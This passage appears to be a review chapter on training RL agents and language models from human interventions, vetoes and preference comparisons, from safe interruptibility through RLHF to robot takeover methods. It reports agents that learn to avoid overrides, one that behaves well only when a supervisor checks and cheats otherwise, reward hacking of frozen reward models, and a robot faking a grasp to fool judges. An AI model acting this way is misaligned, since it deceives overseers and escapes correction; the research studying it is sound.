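The penalty in HIRL teaches the agent to avoid whatever gets it overridden, but sometimes the operator wants the agent to learn nothing from an override. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

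Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as though nobody ever will again. Whether it does so can depend on a detail of the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent does next:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

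Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning considers every action a′ available in the next state s′ and uses the value of the best one. In Sarsa, a′ is the action actually taken next, even if the operator forced it. Suppose that the shutdown counts as a forced action and that there is no discounting. Going outside earns no immediate reward, but Q-learning values it at 1 because the best next action is to carry in a box, so the robot goes out. Sarsa values going outside at 0.5, the average over trips that ended with a box and trips that ended with a shutdown, so the robot stays in to avoid the shutdown. With a small change, Sarsa would ignore overrides as Q-learning does. It would draw a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator forced.

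The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent still tries every action now and then, so interruptions can't be certain from the start. A HIRL overseer blocks a catastrophic action every time, which violates that assumption. Without the penalty, a Q-learning agent under a perfect overseer would never learn what the blocked action leads to.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one where the agent can disable its own off switch. The paper explained the difference between algorithms by saying that off-policy ones such as Q-learning are indifferent to overrides, while on-policy ones such as Sarsa are not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation is wrong, because the modified version of Sarsa is on-policy and also ignores overrides. The difference depends on whether the quantity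 that the algorithm tries to maximise takes overrides into account.

The demonstration used a task that the agent can perform in a simulation or in reality. Finishing the task as intended earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor overrides the agent's real action and ends the episode with a reward of −3.

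| Algorithm | Where the agent goes | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Modified Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 3 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended the same way. Standard Sarsa accounts for overrides on later steps but not on the current one, so its agent retreated to the simulation, where nobody checks. An evolution strategy keeps the policies with the best overall scores, without modeling individual steps, and it produced an agent that behaved well only in the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the worst scores may be the best to have, because they cheat openly and the supervisor can see that the reward needs fixing.

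Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, the agent can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. The algorithms that did not tamper with the off switch also drank the whisky, because they ignored the random moves just as they ignored the operator's overrides.

All of these results depend on which action the training record contains. If the record pairs the outcome with the action the agent proposed rather than the one the operator substituted, the override appears to be part of the environment, and even Q-learning will take it into account when choosing actions. HIRL does this deliberately when it attaches the penalty to the proposed action. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes other systems that train on the safe replacement or on both actions.

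Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of the agent's own choices, may learn nothing from an override. According to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), a common set-up leaves the overridden steps out of the update, so the policy can stay unreliable in the states where people intervened most often. The usual remedy is to also train the policy to imitate the overriding actions.

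Longer takeovers also make it harder to assign credit correctly. If a person rescues a robot and the robot then completes its task, a simple algorithm credits the success to every earlier step, including the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by assigning credit or blame for the outcome only to the robot's actions after the person hands back control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes TORL-VLA, a robot system that also gives no credit to the actions before a takeover.

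Vetoes only show an agent what to avoid, but the Atari agents could always learn what to aim for from the game's score. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that had little besides interventions to learn from. They trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor that intervened only if the lander came down too fast near the ground. With a reward of −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so it drew no interventions but never landed.

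Avoiding interventions is enough to teach a task only if the supervisor objects to nearly every departure from good behaviour. An overseer who vetoes catastrophes alone leaves a great many policies open, most of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an earlier policy that is poor but knows something about the task, and they charge the agent for departing from it. At each step the agent's objective is

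−φ(s, a) − ω · D

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how far the new policy differs from the old one in that state, and ω sets the weight of the difference. The lander trained this way did land. The supervisors in these experiments were programs, so how well the method works with people is still open.

### Which remedies later researchers took up

Saunders and colleagues ended by suggesting ways to reduce the human labour, including Blockers that need fewer examples and model-based agents. Model-based agents learn to predict what an action will do, so they might recognise a catastrophic action without trying it.

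Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, combined human intervention with model-based planning. Their agent first learned a model of its environment, then planned by simulating many random sequences of actions and taking the first action of the most rewarding one. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. The planner's successful episodes later gave an ordinary policy-gradient agent a head start.

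In a small grid world where the agent has to keep out of the water, Prakash and colleagues compared Blockers trained on the behaviour of a planner with Blockers trained on the behaviour of a model-free agent. After 1,000 human-labelled steps, the planner's Blocker agreed with the person 89% of the time and the other Blocker 78%. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. The researchers think the planner explored more randomly and so gave its Blocker a better mix of examples. This fits another suggestion on the 2017 list, to let agents seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to stop them.

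With Blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the full system had 22 catastrophes in this world, compared with 157 for a policy-gradient agent with a Blocker. In an even smaller world of 16 squares, it had 7, compared with 54. These are large reductions, but neither system reached zero. A world this small also has few places where a dangerous gap could go unnoticed.

Saunders and colleagues had also thought that imitating human demonstrations could give an agent a safer start. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, did this with a simulated drone that had to land on a small platform. A person first flew it by joystick, then watched it fly and took over whenever it strayed. Combining demonstrations with interventions worked better than demonstrations alone and needed 32% less data on average.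 The method had no Blocker, so the person still had to watch.

The suggestion that later systems followed most directly was to let the overseer take a break and call them back when the agent nears unfamiliar or dangerous states. *UniIntervene++* (2026) cites ThriftyDAgger as one such system, which decides when to call for help based on novelty and risk. Saunders and colleagues wrote that such a system can prevent every catastrophe only if it never misses a new kind of danger.

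*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses something similar to the Blocker. A robot's learned model of the world includes a part that predicts whether a person would take over. This prediction steers the policy directly rather than vetoing actions, and the designers deliberately kept it out of the reward. A penalty added to the reward, as in HIRL, affects the estimated value of every state that leads up to it, so an error in predicting the person would spread to those estimates too.

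People who supervise real training also step in for reasons that an Atari Blocker would struggle to learn. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks and found that they tended to intervene when progress stalled. A network that sees only the current state and action can detect that a paddle is near the bottom of the screen, but not that an arm has been stuck for ten seconds.

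## Comparing pairs of short clips: the 2017 preference experiment

The overseers who vetoed actions in Atari games had to check every action the agent proposed, and the agent's goal still had to come from the game's score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents without live oversight or the score. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A few hours of these choices were enough to train agents that played for the equivalent of weeks.

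### Three processes side by side

Training consists of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts. In the second, a program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. The third refits the reward model to the person's answers and passes the new version to the agent. Because the processes don't wait for one another, the agent continues with the latest reward model while the person is away.

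The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", which makes the program discard the pair. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the Atari judges first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent got into that situation. The learning algorithm works out which earlier actions led to the good and bad moments, whereas TAMER's trainers had to think about an action's consequences.

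In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the agent information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues also removed these less obvious signals so that the agent could learn the goal only from the comparisons.

### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives every step a number, although nobody has judged a single step. To fit it, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

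P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if they chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2. Then P is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so choosing clip 2 changes the reward model more. Over thousands of answers, the steps that tend to appear in the chosen clips get higher predicted rewards.

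People sometimes press the wrong key, however large the difference between the clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The change matters most when the reward model is confident:

| Gap between the clips' total rewards | Predicted chance that the person picks the higher clip | Loss if they pick the lower one | The same loss, if 10% of answers are random |
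|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Without the correction, a single slip on an obvious pair could outweigh dozens of correct answers.

### Five hours of judging for 900 hours of play

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Atari, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons improved substantially in most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Q\*bert they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human judgments worked better than the score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but people also rewarded it for getting closer.

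Each of these results with human feedback comes from a single run. For most other tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In Atari, agents trained on human answers often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program.

People took three to five seconds on average to judge each comparison, and a full experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps with 5,500 human judgments, or about one per 9,100 steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. At 15 steps a second, the whole run amounts to about 926 hours of play.

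Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of labeling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

The method can also replace a reward function that is hard to write. The researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work. Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

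### When the labels come too early

The researchers spread their questions over the run but asked more near the start. In Atari, the person answered 500 questions before training began, and the rate of questions then fell roughly in proportion to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of steps so far. After 45 million steps, they were asking questions at a tenth of the initial rate.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start instead, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and endlessly repeated the same sequence of shots. This happened because the reward model had captured only part of the game. An untrained player probably loses many points and wins few, which gives the judge few chances to mark a won point. The Road Runner Blocker, also trained on a beginner's play, had a similar weakness.

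Even with late labels, a reward model that was good enough for one agent can have errors that the next agent finds. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs, with labels from every stage of training, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found behaviour that earned more and more predicted reward while the true score collapsed.

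In ordinary runs, reward hacking appeared in the clips once it became common, and the new labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Most of their labels came from a program, but in the runs with human judges, people labelled a batch of clip pairs about every six hours, during which the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps. The method needs people to keep returning throughout training, but they don't have to be watching when the agent finds a loophole in the reward model.

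Human judges also made mistakes that more labels could not fix. They mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games, but their attempts to be helpful did more harm. In Montezuma's Revenge they rated clips lower when the agent died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created "reward pits" where it repeated the same fruitless moves.

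### Which pairs to show

Each answer takes the person a few seconds, so Christiano and colleagues tried asking about the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed the person the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation, because the difference between predictions does not measure how much an answer would improve the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found that the method gave no benefit over random choice and slowed training down, so they dropped it.

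Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and recorded which clips each method selected. The clips chosen for uncertainty mostly showed places the agent no longer visited. An answer about such a clip can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent. Choosing clips only from recent behaviour worked better, and performance fell when even 20% of the pairs came from the agent's whole history. The explanation best fits systems that keep a large store of old behaviour, and probably fits the 2017 experiment less well.

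Other results favour asking about uncertain pairs. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) found this better than the alternatives, even though the simulated teacher judged more of these pairs to be ties. In *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, it brought a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour in each question mattered much more. In the 2017 experiments, single frames were much less useful than clips, partly because a judge needs a moment to understand even a very short scene. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this held.

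### PEBBLE: fewer questions from more reuse

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms because the reward model keeps changing, which leaves old steps with outdated rewards. This made runs longer and gave the judge more behaviour to keep up with. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used an off-policy algorithm instead and recalculated the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changed, so the agent could learn from old experience using the latest judgments.

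The agent also explored before anyone judged it. A new agent moves at random, which makes it hard to say which of two clips is better. During this phase, the agent received a reward for reaching states far from any it had visited, so the judge's first clips showed a wider range of behaviour.

With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The 2017 method did not match that agent even with 2,100. The researchers themselves taught the one-legged robot to backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 four years earlier. They also used 200 comparisons to teach a simulated walker to walk on both legs, after it had earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward function while hopping on one. No experiment took more than an hour of human time.

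### From clips to text

Comparing two pieces of text takes longer than comparing two clips. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt. About 5,000 choices were enough to make a language model write in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The model wrote 2 million continuations during training, or 400 for each choice. For summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 choices, which lowers the ratio to 33 continuations per choice.

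On the style tasks, the results were the same whether people judged only the original model's text or kept judging new text as the model improved. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained with continuous labelling about two thirds of the time (the paper gives both 64% and 71%). But continuous labelling was hard to manage. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time anyone noticed a careless labeller, the reward model had already learned from some of that labeller's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, and training the reward model and then the language model after each batch. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed this advice, with paid training for labellers and checks on how often they agreed.

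*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the recipe widely known by using it to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total number of comparisons lies between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

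In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored each answer. Treating the whole answer as one step, the reward was

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards unusual text that the reward model has no basis for judging. It partly makes up for the lack of fresh labels, since most of the comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

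Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. For labellers whose choices were not in the training data, the reward models predicted about 70% of choices correctly, close to the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

### How few labels are enough now

The largest recent saving comes from a return to continuous labelling. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared two ways of training a 9-billion-parameter language model. In the conventional method, the original model wrote all the responses, and training started after all the choices had been collected. The new method updated both the reward model and the language model slightly after every 64 choices.

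The new method also used uncertainty to select questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a program picked the pair on which 100 slightly different reward models disagreed most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral." All the responses came from the current model, so the mismatch that Hu and colleagues found was very unlikely to arise.

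With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched what the conventional one achieved with 200,000. If each choice takes a minute, which is only a guess, that is about 330 hours of work instead of 3,300. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with the new method would achieve as much as a billion with the conventional one, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

However, these choices came from a larger reward model trained on real human judgments, not from people. This simulator drew each answer from Bradley-Terry probabilities, exactly as the learning algorithm assumes, whereas real labellers get tired and take shortcuts. The same simulator scored the finished models, so the test could not show whether they had learned to exploit its errors. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a smaller saving from a similar idea, with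 equal or better results from as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics also simulates human judges with a known reward function, because people cost too much. An exception is *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task. The learned rewards were significantly better when the system started from a prior estimate of the reward, and when it explained which feature of the task it was unsure about. Some participants found the explanation helpful, while others felt it restricted them to one feature when they wanted to weigh several.

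Researchers can also collect several labels from each viewing. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched two videos of a real robot side by side and judged them on several criteria, some of which they wrote themselves. This took less time per label than asking for one overall preference.

### What sampled clips miss

A judge of clips sees only what the program selects. In the Atari runs, 5,500 comparisons showed people 11,000 clips from a run that contained about 2 million. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one clip in 10,000, or 200 times in the run. If the program picks clips at random, the chance that nobody ever sees it is

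(1 − 1/10,000)^11,000 ≈ 33%

If the behaviour appears in one clip in 100,000, it occurs 20 times in the run, but there is about a 90% chance that the judge never sees it. Behaviour that emerges late is even easier to miss, because most of the questions come early. Even a judge who sees the behaviour does so only after it has happened, so comparisons can't replace a veto where a single accident is unacceptable.

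Judges can also watch a failure and mistake it for success. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The failure was harder to notice with text. The summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained with 60,000 choices copied 71% of their sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles straight from the source. Yet labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Some labellers probably also checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers did not catch this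 during training, and the same labelling service judged the final models, so the models appeared to have succeeded.

Even accurate comparisons may give an agent too little information about safety. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compared types of feedback by the minutes of human time they took. After 20 minutes, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than agents trained on occasional labels. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on how often the agent strayed onto the grass, the study's measure of safety. After 40 minutes, only a method in which people also gave reasons for their choices stood out on that measure.

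## Taking over a robot when it gets stuck: HIL-SERL and RECAP

A person who can take over a robot's controls can stop a failure and demonstrate a fix, while people who compare clips see the failure only after it has happened. Takeovers are usually human-gated, meaning the person watches the robot work and steps in when it gets stuck or is about to break something.

Takeovers can repair a weakness of imitation learning, in which a policy copies demonstrations without any reward. The policy makes small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes larger ones. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLIF* that the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length. If an expert supplies the right actions for the situations the robot gets into by itself, the error grows only in proportion to the length. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) collects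 those actions through takeovers and trains the policy to imitate them. However, a policy that only imitates has no way to become much better than the operator it copies.

### HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) uses the same kind of takeover but trains the policy on reward. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to teach robot arms twelve tasks, such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard, threading a timing belt over two pulleys and fitting together the panels of an IKEA shelf.

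To prepare for each task, the operator spends about ten minutes controlling the arm. The operator first uses a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on the camera images detects when the task is finished, generally with more than 95% accuracy, and gives the robot a reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations of about ten seconds each, which adds three to five minutes, not counting the time to reset the scene.

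During training, the system stores steps in two buffers:

| Source of the step | Demonstration buffer | Reinforcement learning buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | Yes | No |
| The operator's actions during takeovers | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's own actions | No | Yes |

Each training batch takes half of its steps from each buffer, so the algorithm trains on human actions far more often than if it sampled all steps equally. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, a demonstrated step is ten times as likely to enter a batch as one of the robot's own. A correction is eleven times as likely, because it is in both buffers. The algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from human actions and still choose different ones.

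At first, the operator took over often and for long stretches to show the robot how to finish the task from various positions. As the policy improved, short corrections were enough, and by the end of training the operator had stopped intervening. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator corrected specific mistakes and otherwise left it to explore.

Each of the twelve policies succeeded in all 100 test trials. Most had trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, including resets and pauses, though the timing belt took six. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable. The imitation method for ten of the tasks was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers as reinforcement learning. In the other two, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object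 in a pan, a person can hardly step in halfway, so the researchers trained the policies just to copy demonstrations. Without those two tasks, the imitation average is 54%.

The reinforcement learning policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for policies trained by imitation. Discounting future rewards favours speed, whereas imitation reproduces the operator's pace. The reinforcement learning policies also recovered from mishaps. When the researchers forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot grasped the part again and carried on.

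The takeovers mattered more for some tasks than for others. Luo, Xu and colleagues retrained three policies with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for fitting a car dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot learned none of the three tasks.

Most of the human labour was watching the robot, and this did not decrease as interventions became rarer. The memory card task, for example, took about ten minutes of preparation and then 90 minutes of training. All twelve tasks together took 23.75 hours of training. That is little by the standards of robot learning, but each run teaches only one narrow skill.

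### Rescues that mislead the robot

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. The value function then overestimates how well the robot is doing, especially early in training, and this can make training unstable. A likely reason is that the robot's mistakes before a takeover get credit for the operator's success.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by recording how each takeover ends. If the operator makes a brief correction and hands back control, the system uses the operator's actions only as examples of reasonable behaviour. If the operator continues until the task is finished, those actions also count as successful experience. After either kind of takeover, the algorithm lowers the estimated value of up to ten robot actions just before it. The operator can also mark a position as unrecoverable, which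 trains the value function to predict failure there. On five tasks, robots trained this way reached 90% success without help in 18 to 63 minutes.

### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for one task and updates it while the robot works. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used takeovers to improve a much larger model in batches. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). The model, also named π\*0.6, takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements for two robot arms. It had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before the researchers trained it further on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso.

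In each round, the robots attempt a task hundreds of times with a fixed policy. An operator watches some of these attempts and can take over, while the rest run unsupervised. People label every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then retrain a value function and the policy on all the data collected so far, and can use the new policy to collect another batch. One or two rounds were enough for these tasks.

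The label determines the reward for the whole episode:

- on the last step, 0 for a success or −C for a failure, where C is a large constant
- on every other step, −1

In a successful episode, the rewards still to come add up to minus the number of remaining steps. The value function therefore learns to predict how much longer the robot needs, and it gives a very low value if the robot is likely to fail. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so an espresso attempt that lasts 200 seconds has 10,000 steps, and a single label for it has a leverage of 10,000.

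To find out which actions helped, the researchers look 50 steps ahead and calculate the advantage:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 3,000 steps. If, 50 steps later, it predicts 2,900 more, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If it predicts 2,980 more, the advantage is −30, because the robot is 30 steps behind.

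RECAP reduces this number to an indicator with two values. During training, the model's input includes the words "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to imitate every action, good or bad, given its indicator. When the robot goes to work, the input always includes "Advantage: positive", so the model can learn from failed attempts without repeating them. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10%.

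The operator's corrections are exempt from this test and always count as positive. This prevents a possible error, since the operator may start a rescue by backing the robot away, which the value function would score as lost time. Amin and colleagues call the exemption reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. But that is a strong assumption, and they also write that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

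RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. For box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round and reached twice the original level after the second.

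The corrections took a lot of human time. The last column below estimates the time needed to watch the corrected episodes if each ran for the maximum time allowed in the tests.

| Task | Episodes without corrections | Episodes with corrections | Share corrected | Hours to watch the corrected episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 39% | 40 |
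| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | 38% | 120 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | 51% | 24 |

Nobody had to watch the remaining episodes live, but people still had to judge the outcome of each one and reset the scene.

Amin and colleagues think corrections are useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find by itself. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, and an operator can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed by briefly taking control, so the robot has to refine those through its own practice. The T-shirt results support this view, since successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds without any corrections. By then the robot was working at close to an expert's speed, which made it hard to correct. On the other three tasks, the final policies learned from both kinds of episode, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

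In another test, the researchers wanted to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. They write that it learned this without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 corrected episodes for the same test, so it is unclear whether corrections contributed to the result.

### A takeover as a penalty

In HIL-SERL and RECAP, the reward depends on whether the task succeeded, and a takeover supplies examples of what to do. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) instead derives the whole reward from the operator's decision to step in. Luo, Dong and colleagues argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when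 it should have avoided the situation.

The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so there is no reward for finishing the task. The operator may control the robot for a few steps before handing back control. The algorithm also trains on those steps but doesn't rely on them being good.

Luo, Dong and colleagues prove limits on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

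RLIF: shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: shortfall ≤ V\* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the operator's own driving, and V_ref is the value of the policy the operator judges the robot against. In the last term, δ is how much worse than the operator's own action the robot's must look before the operator takes over, and ε is how often the learned policy departs from the human one. Suppose V\* is 100, V_exp is 40 and V_ref is 90. If we ignore the last term, DAgger may fall short of the best policy by up to 60, and RLIF by up to 10. The proof assumes that the operator is more likely to take over when the robot's action is worse than the operator's own.

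They tested this assumption in simulation by varying when a program took over from the agent. In one version, the program stepped in 95% of the time when the agent's action looked clearly worse than its own. In the other, it stepped in at random. A score of 100 corresponds to a very good expert:

| Simulated task | Score of the intervening program | RLIF, takeovers after worse actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
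|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A supervising program that could barely walk thus trained an excellent walker, but only by intervening at the right moments. It judged actions with a separate value function, which could be much better than the policy it used when it took over. When the researchers made this value function less accurate, the trained policies got worse. They also tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

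Pronovost and colleagues' lander avoided intervention by staying in the air. The agent in RLIF had fewer ways to avoid it, because the simulated supervisor intervened in response to almost any action clearly worse than its own.

### When people step in, and how well they drive

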